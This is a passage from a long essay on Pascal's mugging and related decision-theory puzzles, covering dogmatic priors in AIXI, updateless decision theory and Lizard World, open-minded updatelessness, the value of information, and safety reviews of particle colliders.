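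If ε is 0.01, the threatening environment has about 99 percent of the total weight. While the agent obeys, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, so by Bayes' rule nothing it sees can change their relative weights. Disobeying is worth at most about 0.0099, because the agent is 99 percent sure that it would get nothing. The agent will therefore obey as long as it expects more than 0.01 from the policy, and while it does, it will never find out whether the threat was real.

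For example, the agent might earn a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly in a string of zeros and ones. A dogmatic prior can hold it to a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that cares only about its next reward is immune, because the threat concerns later rewards. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* later extended the proof to sets of environments that don't include the mixture. The extended proof pairs each environment with a copy that punishes any departure from the policy, and gives the copy far more weight than the original.

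This threat works differently from the mugger's. With rewards capped at 1, a threat of weight *p* can reduce the value of disobeying by at most *p*. To stop an agent from leaving a policy worth 0.5 for one that would otherwise be worth 1, the threat needs a weight of at least one half. A weight of 10⁻²⁰ could change the agent's choice only between policies of nearly equal value. Leike and Hutter's agent obeys because it is almost certain that disobeying would bring an ordinary punishment, while Pascal pays because the promised reward is enormous, though almost impossible. Bounding utility stops a tiny weight on an enormous payoff from reversing your decision, but it doesn't protect you from a bad prior.

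The programming language behind the dogmatic prior can be close to an ordinary one. With ε at one in a thousand, Leike and Hutter calculate that it needs only about ten extra bits to run any program from the ordinary language. Such a small difference hardly matters for prediction, because the next observation arrives whatever you guessed and lets you correct your mistakes. But an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so its mistakes about other actions can go uncorrected. Leike and Hutter call the dogmatic language unnatural, but they know of no accepted test for a natural one. Requiring short translations to and from a reference language would still leave the problem of choosing the reference.

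The same paper proves a formal version of the point about judging priors by their own numbers. Researchers had proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score when the test uses AIXI's own prior. But if AIXI's first move is to go left, you can write a prior that puts nearly all its weight on a world where going left leads to hell, with a reward of 0 forever, and any other first move leads to a reward of 1 forever. Under that prior, AIXI scores close to 0 and some other agents score close to 1. Under another universal prior, an agent that does nothing gets almost the highest score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is the best agent only relative to a choice of prior.

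A more modest standard is that no other policy should do at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI meets it, but so does every other policy, since for any two policies there is a computable environment that rewards the first and punishes the second. Each of the three strangers relied on the same fact when he found a prior that favored the action he had in mind.

One remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still describes AIXI's dependence on its prior as a problem, and suggests easing it with Thompson sampling. An agent that uses this method picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its credence in that hypothesis, and acts for a while as if it were true. With the dogmatic prior above, the agent would disobey about one time in a hundred and might discover that the threat was empty.

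Thompson sampling would also make the agent almost immune to the mugger. If its credence in his story is 10⁻¹⁶, it will act on the story about once in 10¹⁶ attempts, however much he promises. But it would treat serious risks the same way. If it thought its house had a 1 percent chance of burning down, it would go without insurance 99 percent of the time. And if the threat of hell is real, the agent would get there by exploring. Leike and Hutter similarly object that another exploring agent has to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

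### Acting on the best or worst hypothesis

Payoffs can also guide an agent that considers several hypotheses without weighting them by probability. Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent starts with a finite list of possible environments that includes the true one. It follows the best policy for the environment in which it could get the most reward. When an observation contradicts that environment, the agent rules it out and switches to the most rewarding one left. If the environments involve chance, the agent drops any that make its observations much less probable than the best-fitting environment does.

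If the environments don't involve chance, this agent is certain to end up acting as well as possible. Each disappointment removes a hypothesis, so the agent can be disappointed only finitely many times. After the last disappointment, it gets the reward it hoped for, which is at least as much as the true environment could offer. The proof also limits how long the mistakes can last. With ten hypotheses, and each reward counting for 90 percent as much as the one before, the agent falls more than 0.1 short of the best possible total (which can't exceed 10) on at most 460 steps.

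*Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) sets out axioms of rationality for agents that can keep only a limited number of hypotheses in mind. In this setting, a promised payoff is a reason to act on a hypothesis, although the agent doesn't have to believe it. An unlikely but rewarding possibility may be worth trying once as exploration.

But an optimist is even easier to mug than Pascal. If his list of hypotheses includes the mugger being honest, he hands over the wallet without asking how probable that is. When no reward comes the next day, he crosses the hypothesis off and has lost only one wallet. Now suppose the list is infinite and includes the hypotheses that the Operator will pay after the first wallet, after the second, after the third and so on. Each disappointment leaves an equally attractive hypothesis about the next wallet,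 so the optimist never stops paying. Sunehag and Hutter's guarantee covers only finite lists and some infinite ones that a finite list can approximate closely. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proves that, for any reasonable way of discounting future rewards, no agent can eventually act optimally in every deterministic computable environment, whatever rule it follows.

The optimist's list of hypotheses must also leave out unlimited rewards. If it includes promises of 10¹⁸ happy days, 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and so on, the optimist has no best hypothesis to follow. Promises that the optimist could never check are an equally serious problem. Sunehag and Hutter's agent sees every reward it gets, but the target of a mugger who offers to save lives in another dimension might never find out if the offer was false.

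An agent can check some promises only by taking a step it can't undo. The guarantee is that the agent will eventually do the best it can from the situation it is then in, which may be homelessness if it has given the mugger its house.

Maximin rules instead choose the action with the best worst case. A maximin chooser refuses Bostrom's mugger, because the worst outcome of paying is losing the wallet for nothing. Yudkowsky's mugger makes a threat. The optimist assumes that it is a bluff and keeps the five dollars, but the maximin chooser pays, however improbable the threat is, because in the worst case refusing kills 3^^^^3 people. If you add the hypothesis that a perverse mugger will kill them all if you *do* pay, both actions have the same worst case and the rule can't choose between them. The decision therefore depends on which hypotheses are in the set.

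The agent in Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) ranks its models of the world by their probability given the evidence, and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover a fixed share of its belief, such as 95 percent. It then follows the policy with the best worst case among those models. It ignores the mugger's threat if more probable models already cover that share. If one of the models it keeps gives zero reward whatever the agent does, every policy has the same worst case, and the agent asks a human or other trusted mentor to choose. Cohen and Hutter prove that such ties happen only finitely many times if the true rewards always stay above some positive minimum.

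Both rules therefore need to choose the set without using the payoffs. If a large enough promised or threatened payoff could get a hypothesis into the set, anyone who could name a large number would control the agent. A cutoff based on probability prevents this, but it can exclude real dangers. A catastrophe with a 1 percent chance may fall outside the 95 percent, and the agent will then take no precautions against it. Raising the share would bring it in, but a hypothesis with a weight of 10⁻¹⁶ is also certain to enter the set once the share exceeds 1 − 10⁻¹⁶.

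## Can an imagined world control an agent that never revises its prior?

Leike and Hutter's agent kept obeying an empty threat because everything it saw fitted the threat as well as it fitted the alternatives. Clear evidence against the threat would have made it stop. An updateless agent might obey even after seeing such evidence, because it judges its options by its original prior, which still gives weight to worlds the agent has since ruled out. The motivation for such an agent comes from counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that is not a version of Pascal's mugging.

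### Counterfactual mugging

In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), you meet Omega, a being that predicts people's choices reliably and never lies. Omega has just tossed a fair coin. It came up tails, so Omega asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay after tails. You will never meet Omega again.

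Now that the coin has landed tails, paying costs you $100 and gets you nothing. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying was worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. But you hear about it only after the toss. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, the two most common decision theories both give inconsistent advice here. Someone who follows either of them will refuse when Omega asks, but would have seen the value of agreeing if asked beforehand.

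In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai proposed what became known as updateless decision theory to avoid this inconsistency. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility under its original prior, then takes the action that policy assigns to what it has observed, so it pays Omega.

An updateless agent can still respond to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, an urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and the agent has to state the probability that each ball drawn will be red. To get the best average score, the agent answers 1/2 for the first ball, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two, the same probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. The agent acts differently from an ordinary Bayesian only when what happens in one world depends on what it would do in another, as Omega's prize after heads depends on what you would do after tails.

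Pascal's mugger is almost certainly lying, and his argument relies on a tiny probability of an enormous reward. Omega is honest, the coin is fair and the prize is only $10,000, so bounding your utility or ignoring tiny probabilities doesn't get you out of paying Omega. The case is difficult because you already know you won't get the prize. Bostrom's Pascal, who acts on his present credences, would refuse Omega even though he pays the mugger. Someone else could consistently pay Omega and refuse the mugger.

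### Lizard World

Abram Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) describes a world that could make an updateless agent refuse Omega. The agent's prior gives it equal chances of ending up on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards admire people who update on evidence, and they give a large reward to anyone whose policy is to act that way, including on Earth. If the reward is large enough, the agent refuses Omega even after finding itself on Earth, where there are no such lizards, because it still calculates with a 50 percent chance of Lizard World.

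Suppose Lizard World has a prior weight of *w*, its reward is R dollars, and Omega is certain to play its game if the agent is on Earth. The agent refuses Omega when

*w*R > (1 − *w*) × 4,950

Any reward above $4,950 is enough if the weight is one half. If the weight is one in a million, the lizards would have to offer about $4.95 billion.

An ordinary Bayesian would refuse Omega anyway, so comparing the two agents requires a different example. Suppose the lizards pay $1 million to anyone who would leave a $100 note lying on a pavement on Earth, and Lizard World has a prior weight of 1 percent. Both agents now find themselves on Earth, looking at a note.

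The updateless agent values a policy of picking up the note at 0.99 × $100 = $99 and a policy of leaving it at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, so it leaves the note.

The Bayesian first updates on what it has seen. If its observations are a million times more probable on Earth than in Lizard World, the odds of being in Lizard World fall from 1:99 to 1:99 million. The Bayesian might still suspect that the lizards have built a fake street to test it, but leaving the note is now worth only about one cent, so it picks up the $100. More evidence would reduce the value of leaving the note further for the Bayesian, but the updateless agent would still leave it however much evidence it had.

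The updateless agent is making a good trade by the standards of its prior. Demski imagines a critic who says that such an agent departs from what is best in its own world only when it has a good reason. He replies that a reason based on the prior is good only if the prior is good. In a puzzle like Nesov's, we assume that the coin is fair and that the agent knows the rules. A real agent has to learn what situation it is in, so it needs a broad prior, such as Solomonoff's, that gives some weight to a great many worlds, including some that contain lizards.

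The same problem can arise without lizards. In the discussion below the essay, Demski describes an agent that thinks puppies and rainbows are equally likely to be what it should value. Filling the universe with puppies is worth 90 if puppies matter, and filling it with rainbows is worth 100 if rainbows matter. If the agent can find out which is true, its best policy is to make whichever matters, which has an expected value of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows.

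Now suppose that, under each hypothesis, what happens in the universe where the other is true also matters. If rainbows matter, they matter in both universes, so always making rainbows has an expected value of ½ × (100 + 100) = 100. Making whichever one the agent learns it should value is still worth 95. The agent will therefore make rainbows even after learning that it should value puppies. Demski calls hypotheses like these "nosy neighbors".

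### Would a sensible prior keep the lizards out?

One reader of Demski's essay doubted that the problem was unique to updateless agents. A Bayesian might believe that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward people after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. The reader suggested that a reasonable prior would give such gods a low probability for either kind of agent.

Demski agreed that the apple-hating god is also a problem, but thought it easier to deal with. A hypothesis about a god assigns probabilities to observations, so evidence can count against it. A prior that favours simplicity will also tend to penalize elaborate gods, and someone training the agent can correct its estimates of what its actions are worth. An updateless agent considers only the prior weight of Lizard World, which evidence and training do not reduce. Demski doubted that a preference for simplicity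 would rule Lizard World out.

He acknowledged that a prior designed to exclude worlds like this is inaccurate if reality can contain them. He compared the exclusion to the assumption, common in theories of learning, that the environment contains no fatal traps. Researchers make that assumption because learning by exploration is hard to justify without it, although the real world contains such traps.

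Another reader pointed out that some worlds might reward exactly what the lizards punish, so the two could cancel. Demski admitted he had overstated how easily lizards would take control. But he thought it unlikely that everything would cancel, and he expected that other worlds would often influence an updateless agent with a broad prior more than its knowledge of its own world would.

Readers of Nesov's post had debated a similar case in 2009. A commenter called Caspian imagined No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, paying Omega is the better policy only when 4,950(1 − *p*) is greater than 10,000*p*, so *p* must be below about 33 percent. (One commenter got 9/29, or 31 percent, by in effect treating Omega's $100 as $1,000.) Someone objected that once Omega is standing in front of you, No-mega is too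 improbable to matter. The reply was that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update on having met Omega.

Bounded utility limits what the lizards can offer, and Demski thought it might also weaken their influence over what the agent does on Earth. A hypothesis about lizards who care specifically about Earth has to identify Earth, so it is longer and gets less weight under a simplicity prior. Lizards who judge behaviour in every world are easier to describe, but if their total reward is limited and they spread it over all those worlds, only a little of it will depend on what the agent does on Earth. Demski then found a way around this. The lizards could reward only agents who refuse Omega in every world, so that paying once on Earth would forfeit the entire reward.

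Another objection was that agents have limited computing power and should spend it on more probable worlds, and that lizards with similar limits would have little reason to think about Earth. Demski similarly suggests in the essay that a limited agent can believe in only finitely many links between its own choices and events in other worlds, so its limits might automatically give it some protection. But this wouldn't help much against a world that someone had just described to the agent, because the agent wouldn't have to search for it.

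### Updating late, or bargaining between worlds

Demski considers a compromise called Eventual Learning. The agent acts updatelessly on a prior that includes its observations up to some earlier date, and that date keeps moving forward. If the date stays a year behind the present, then after a year on Earth the agent begins to count its early observations against Lizard World, and it will eventually pick up the note.

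The delay also affects how long the agent pays Omega. In one of Demski's variations, Omega returns every week and asks the agent for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which it predicted the agent would pay. An updateless agent pays forever, while an agent that updates after a year stops paying when it updates.

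However, before the toss the agent would have preferred never to stop, so it has a reason to rewrite itself as a fully updateless agent. Demski replied in 2024 that, as far as he knew, nobody had proved that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport have since sketched basic results of that kind for several versions of the theory in *Understanding Trust* (2025). Demski offers Eventual Learning mainly to show how updateless agents can fail to learn, and he doesn't insist that rationality requires it.

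He also suggests treating the possible worlds as parties to a bargain. Suppose you have $500 and Omega will visit five times because of a single toss. John Nash's standard bargaining rule would choose the policy that maximizes your final wealth after heads multiplied by your final wealth after tails. Paying twice leaves you with $20,500 after heads and $300 after tails, for a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying all five times gives zero because you would have nothing left after tails. The rule therefore has you give up some of your wealth in one world to gain more in the other, but not all of it.

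Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) makes this idea more definite. It divides the prior into hypotheses and starts from what each would get if the agent updated on its evidence. The agent then chooses the policy that maximizes the product of the hypotheses' gains over that starting point. In ordinary Nash bargaining, nobody has to accept less than they would get without a deal. The agent therefore wouldn't leave $100 on a pavement on Earth for the sake of Lizard World unless Earth got something in return.

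But the same rule would stop the agent from paying Omega if heads and tails were separate hypotheses, because the agent only loses money after tails. In the later essay *Coherent Care*, Demski explains that the result depends on how finely you divide the possibilities into hypotheses. Putting all worlds in one hypothesis gives ordinary updateless decision theory, and a fine enough division gives an agent that updates on everything. To pay Omega and ignore the lizards, the agent would need to group heads with tails but keep Earth separate from Lizard World.

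### Becoming aware of a crazy opponent

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that commit to a policy before they have thought of all the relevant possibilities. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores any new possibility and keeps to its policy. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known about the possibility, then follows whichever policy still available to it is best under that prior. It does not update the new prior on its evidence.

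Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each either swerves or dares, which means driving straight on. Alice gets 0 if she dares and her opponent swerves, −1 if she swerves and her opponent dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. Her opponent moves first but can predict her policy perfectly. A normal opponent will swerve if Alice's policy is always to dare, while a "crazy" opponent dares whatever she does.

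Suppose Alice's prior probability that her opponent is crazy is *p*. If she always dares, her expected utility is −10*p*. If her policy is to swerve whenever her opponent dares, a normal opponent will exploit this by daring too, so she gets −1 whether or not her opponent is crazy. Swerving is therefore better when *p* is above 1/10.

At first, Alice hasn't thought of crazy opponents. She plans always to dare and expects her opponent to swerve. When her opponent dares, she realizes that they might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she still dares, but if she is open-minded and decides that *p* should have been 1/2, she compares −5 for daring with −1 for swerving and swerves.

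If she decides that *p* should have been 1/20, she compares −0.5 for daring with −1 for swerving, and dares. A normal opponent would have predicted this and swerved, so the driver in front of her must be crazy, and she is going to crash. Being open-minded led her to consider crazy opponents, but it doesn't let her use the evidence that she is facing one.

A normal opponent can also exploit her open-mindedness. If they know that she will settle on a *p* above 1/10, they can dare to make her think of crazy opponents and swerve. Macé and colleagues describe a version of Alice who returns to her original plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit her this way. They prefer the exploitable version because it does what Alice would have wanted if she had known about crazy opponents from the beginning.

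### Can a stranger plant a world by describing it?

Alice's opponent gets her to consider a new hypothesis by acting as if it were true. A stranger might do the same by telling a story. Suppose an open-minded agent has never thought of Lizard World, so its lizards have no influence on the agent. A stranger then describes lizards who would give a vast reward to anyone whose policy on Earth was to hand that stranger five dollars. If the agent decides that this world should have had a prior weight of 10⁻²⁰, a promise of 10²¹ units is enough to make it pay, as it was when the mugger offered a new prior.

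The stranger can even admit that this is Earth and that no lizard will ever reward the agent. An ordinary Bayesian convinced of this would keep the five dollars. The updateless agent would still pay, because it gives Lizard World the weight that world should have had before the conversation.

How much the stranger can influence the agent depends on how the agent sets that weight. The agent shouldn't raise the weight by treating his story as evidence, because it is trying to work out what its prior should have been before it heard the story. Nor should it raise the weight because the reward is large, for the same reasons that a promised payoff can't justify adopting a new prior. These constraints don't determine what the weight should be.

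Macé and colleagues deliberately leave the method for setting priors open. As an unrealistic illustration, they mention treating all the hypotheses you know about as equally likely. Alice would then give crazy opponents a probability of one half as soon as she thought of them. A stranger could easily exploit such an agent by describing nine different lizard worlds, which would reduce Earth's probability to one tenth.

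A simplicity prior offers more protection, but not enough if the agent's utility is unbounded, because the stranger can raise the reward much faster than the longer description lowers its prior weight. An idealized agent with the full Solomonoff prior already gives weight to every computable lizard world, so the stranger cannot introduce a new one, but those worlds are a problem for the agent even without the stranger.

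Hearing about a new possibility might also change more than one weight. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, models an agent that has a degree of confidence in each of several priors and uses the one it trusts most. When the agent becomes aware of something new, its confidence in the priors can shift, and it may abandon the one it was using. If two priors were almost tied, a stranger's story might make the agent switch. The story would then change the agent's beliefs about everything on which the two priors disagree, not just its beliefs about lizards.

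An open-minded agent could later lower the weight it gave the lizards if it found better principles for setting priors. Macé and colleagues want their theory to allow this kind of revision. But the agent would need an argument that the weight had been too high from the start, and another fifty years on Earth without seeing a lizard would not be enough.

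## Must a claim with enormous stakes be investigated?

The obvious way for an agent that learns from evidence to respond to a strange claim is to check it. A milder mugger could exploit this by asking Pascal for an hour of his time, rather than his wallet, to investigate whether Operators of the Seventh Dimension exist. It seems sensible not to pay a stranger, but closed-minded not even to look into the claim when so much might depend on the answer.

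### What a check is worth

The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after you learn something, minus the expected utility of choosing now. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example in which sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 units whatever the weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so you stay in.

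Now suppose you can find out whether it is raining. If it is, you stay in and get 8. If it isn't, going out is worth (14 + 6)/2 = 10, so you go out. Before you look, the expected utility of looking is

⅓ × 8 + ⅔ × 10 ≈ 9.33

This is 1.33 more than you would expect without looking, so finding out is worth up to 1.33 units of effort. On a windy day you will regret it, because you will go out and get 6 instead of 8, but the gain on sunny days more than makes up for this.

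Janina Hosiasson proved a general version of this result in 1931, and I. J. Good proved it again in a better-known 1967 paper. If evidence is true and free, and you update on it by Bayes' rule, you never do worse in expectation by gathering it before you choose. You do better if there is some chance it will show that your present choice isn't the best one. If nothing you could learn would change your choice, the evidence has no practical value and isn't worth any money or effort to gather.

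Suppose Pascal has decided to pay the mugger only if he can confirm the offer. Let *c* be his credence that the offer is real, *t* the chance that an hour of checking would confirm a real offer, M the reward, D the price and K the cost of the hour. If the check never confirms a false offer, it is worth

*c* × *t* × (M − D) − K

With Bostrom's numbers, *c* is 10⁻¹⁶, M is 10¹⁸ happy days and D is 1. If *t* is one half, the first part comes to about 50 happy days, so Pascal should spend the hour and should even be willing to spend seven weeks. If he lowers his credence, the mugger can raise his offer to match and ask for the same seven weeks, which repeats the original mugging with Pascal's time in place of his wallet.

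Pascal in Bostrom's story has little reason to check the mugger's claim. He is willing to pay without checking, for an expected 100 units, so a check could at most save him a wallet worth 1, and only if a negative result would change his mind. If the check misses half of all real Operators, a negative result only cuts his expected reward to 50, and he will still pay. The check would have to catch more than 99 percent of real Operators to change his decision. A larger promise gives him even less reason to check, because the check would have to be more reliable. If the mugger offers 10³⁰ days, it would have to miss fewer than one in 10¹⁴ real Operators.

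The demand for an hour of investigation is therefore aimed at people who already refuse to pay on trust. But they can ask why a calculation that didn't justify handing over a wallet should justify spending an hour.

The result about free evidence can also fail if utility is unbounded. Pettigrew's version assumes that there are only finitely many possibilities. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values every dollar equally and owns a ticket for the St. Petersburg game. Someone is about to tell her what the ticket has won, then offer to swap it for a ticket to another such game if she adds $100. The winnings will be some finite sum, and Lin values a ticket with an unknown result above any finite sum, so she knows she will accept. Before she hears the result, though, the two tickets look equally good and the swap looks like a way to lose $100, so she would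 rather pay $50 not to find out.

Pascal's time is also limited. If a thousand strangers each ask him for an hour, he can't check one claim without putting off the others, so he has to consider what else he could learn in that hour. He might rank the claims by *c* × *t* × M, but then any stranger can move ahead of the others by adding zeros to the reward he promises. The optimistic agents discussed earlier would be even easier to exploit, since they start with the largest reward and ignore its probability.

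### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose Pascal does investigate, and he finds a convincing argument that the mugger is a fraud. His credence can then fall only as far as the reliability of that argument allows. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, make this point about scientific safety reports. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The overall probability is

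P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, which makes the overall probability about a thousand times the report's figure.

The chance that the report's argument is flawed may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can have errors in its calculations, its model of the situation or the theory behind the model. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model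 left out the decay of lithium-7. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before the discovery of radioactivity, which helps to keep the Earth warm.

This correction hardly affects ordinary probabilities, perhaps turning 10 percent into 10.001 percent, but it matters when a report's figure is far smaller than the chance that the report is wrong. A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in a million.

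Ord and colleagues point out that their own argument might be flawed. But even if there is a 90 percent chance that we should take the report's estimate of one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10 percent still raises the overall probability to about one in ten million.

If Pascal's argument against the mugger has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would return him to his original credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the argument can't bring his credence below 10⁻¹⁹. The mugger can offset that reduction by offering a thousand times as much.

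### The collider reviews

Physicists faced this problem in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it might produce strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter. A stable strangelet with a negative charge could absorb ordinary nuclei until it had consumed the Earth.

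The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this argument. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, whatever it makes flies off at nearly the speed of light and would probably break up in its next collision, whereas a collider could make strangelets that hardly move.

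They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide almost head-on in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would end up inside newly forming stars and destroy them, and astronomers would see the explosions. From the observed rate of supernovae, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of making a dangerous strangelet was below 10⁻¹⁹ per collision. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. They concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years.

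The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that the calculation did not show this. An experiment with a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year would probably destroy the Earth if it ran for 500 million years. Over RHIC's planned ten years, the risk could be as high as 2 × 10⁻⁸, which for six billion people means up to 120 expected deaths. Kent thought nobody would have authorized the experiment if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

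Another group of reviewers had described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent criticized it, but the weakest limit in their revised paper, 1 in 100,000, still allowed 60,000 expected deaths. Kent compared this with a British radiation standard that allows at most a one in a million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the whole population, that standard would allow a risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

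All these figures are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it. Kent says that if current theory is correct, the risk is exactly zero. The figure of 120 deaths measures how much danger the astronomical evidence alone cannot rule out.

Ord and colleagues add the chance that the evidence was misread. The strangelet argument takes about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of error overall, which is more than a million times the annual limit. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the safety argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to observe a planet that had been destroyed. They corrected for this and found that the risk was below 10⁻¹² a year, so correcting the flaw did not reveal a danger.

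When CERN was building the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the main worry was that it might create microscopic black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on such black holes evaporating, as Stephen Hawking predicted. No experiment had been sensitive enough to confirm this directly. CERN's next safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), added arguments that would hold even if Hawking was wrong.

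The reviewers calculated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth already amount to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes. If such collisions made stable, charged black holes, the Earth would have stopped billions of them by now, with no visible effect. Stable black holes without a charge could pass through the Earth, but white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop them, and those stars still exist. They concluded that the black holes presented "no conceivable danger".

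Ord and colleagues approved of these layers of argument but didn't think they settled the matter. If we would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and 6.5 billion people are at risk, the second term of the formula must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only 1 in 10,000 arguments this good had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's reviewers, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. For that to be right with the same rate of flaws, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 10⁻³⁶.

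Ord and colleagues may be too pessimistic about the 0.15 percent. A flaw in a safety argument only returns you to the probability you would have had without the argument, and the black-hole disaster requires several unlikely things to be true together: the LHC must be able to make black holes, and they must not decay, must stay neutral and must grow quickly. If each of these had an independent one in ten chance, the chance of disaster given a flaw would be 0.01 percent. That would mean 65 expected deaths, which is within the standard of 1,000. But the one in ten is a guess, and nobody has a measurement to replace it.

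People also disagree about when such an inquiry may stop. Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed accepting any artificial risk smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. Kent objects that a natural risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. For example, an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many people die from other causes.

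### Choosing research by credence and impact

Kent has since used the same kind of multiplication to argue for doing research. In *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026), he multiplies the probability of a discovery by its impact to judge which hypotheses in physics deserve more attention. He gives a credence of 10 percent to one hypothesis, that nature permits measurements that quantum theory forbids. He gives 4 percent to such measurements making computers much more powerful in theory, and 1 percent to their doing so in the medium term. He thinks humans may have about 30 years left to steer fundamental physics before AI takes over. If such a discovery is possible, he would much rather humans made it while they are still designing AI systems.

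He recognizes that this could look like Pascal's mugging. He says that before anyone is swayed by a large value of *p*I, they need a lower bound on *p*, an upper bound on I, and a survey of other hypotheses that score at least as high. These are sensible demands to make of a mugger, who sets no upper limit on his promises, gives no reason for a minimum probability except that you can't rule him out, and wants you to consider his offer without comparing it to others.

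Kent's own proposal doesn't meet them yet. He gives his credences as numbers but describes the impacts in words, such as "Technological and AI revolution", so we can't calculate *p*I and compare it with anything else. His 1 percent also covers only part of what his case requires, because the discovery must also make the future go better if humans are the ones to make it. He argues that credences a thousand times smaller would still justify the research, provided the mugging problem doesn't force us to scale down the impact very substantially.

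Even a thousandth of 1 percent is far higher than the probability of a mugger's claim, and people can bet on credences like Kent's. Kent has staked one case of wine against 100 that physics will go beyond standard quantum measurement theory by 2040, which makes sense if his credence is above about 1 percent. A similar bet on Operators of the Seventh Dimension, at 10¹⁶ to 1, is hard to imagine.

### Muggings and ordinary long shots

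A low probability doesn't by itself make something a mugging, since people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks. Pilots practise for engine failures that almost never cause a fatal crash, and engineers inspect buildings that are very unlikely to collapse. Governments spend a lot of money assessing the risk of a large asteroid impact, a risk Ord and colleagues put at about one in a billion per year.

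Small chances like these can add up. Suppose that crossing a road without looking has a 5 in a million chance of causing a serious injury. If you do it twice a day for fifty years, the chance of at least one such injury is about 17 percent. The mugger's chance of telling the truth is too small to add up like this. If a different mugger approached every person on Earth every day for eighty years, and each had an independent 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being a real Operator, the chance that at least one was real would still be only about 2 percent.

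A mugger can make his offer look more like an ordinary long shot by citing research. In a dialogue by the philosopher Dylan Balfour, *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organization is about to release a plague that will wipe out humanity. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer is also developing a vaccine, he says, but it is £2 short on its electricity bill, so Pascal must buy him a pint. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the story about the brewery one in a million if the plague is real. At the start of the conversation, the mugger had handed him academic papers which estimate that ten quadrillion people could live on Earth in the future. The mugger now multiplies the three numbers:

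10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁶ = 10

The pint would save ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99 percent chance of dying out early from some other cause. With that discount, the pint would still save a tenth of a life in expectation, so he buys it.

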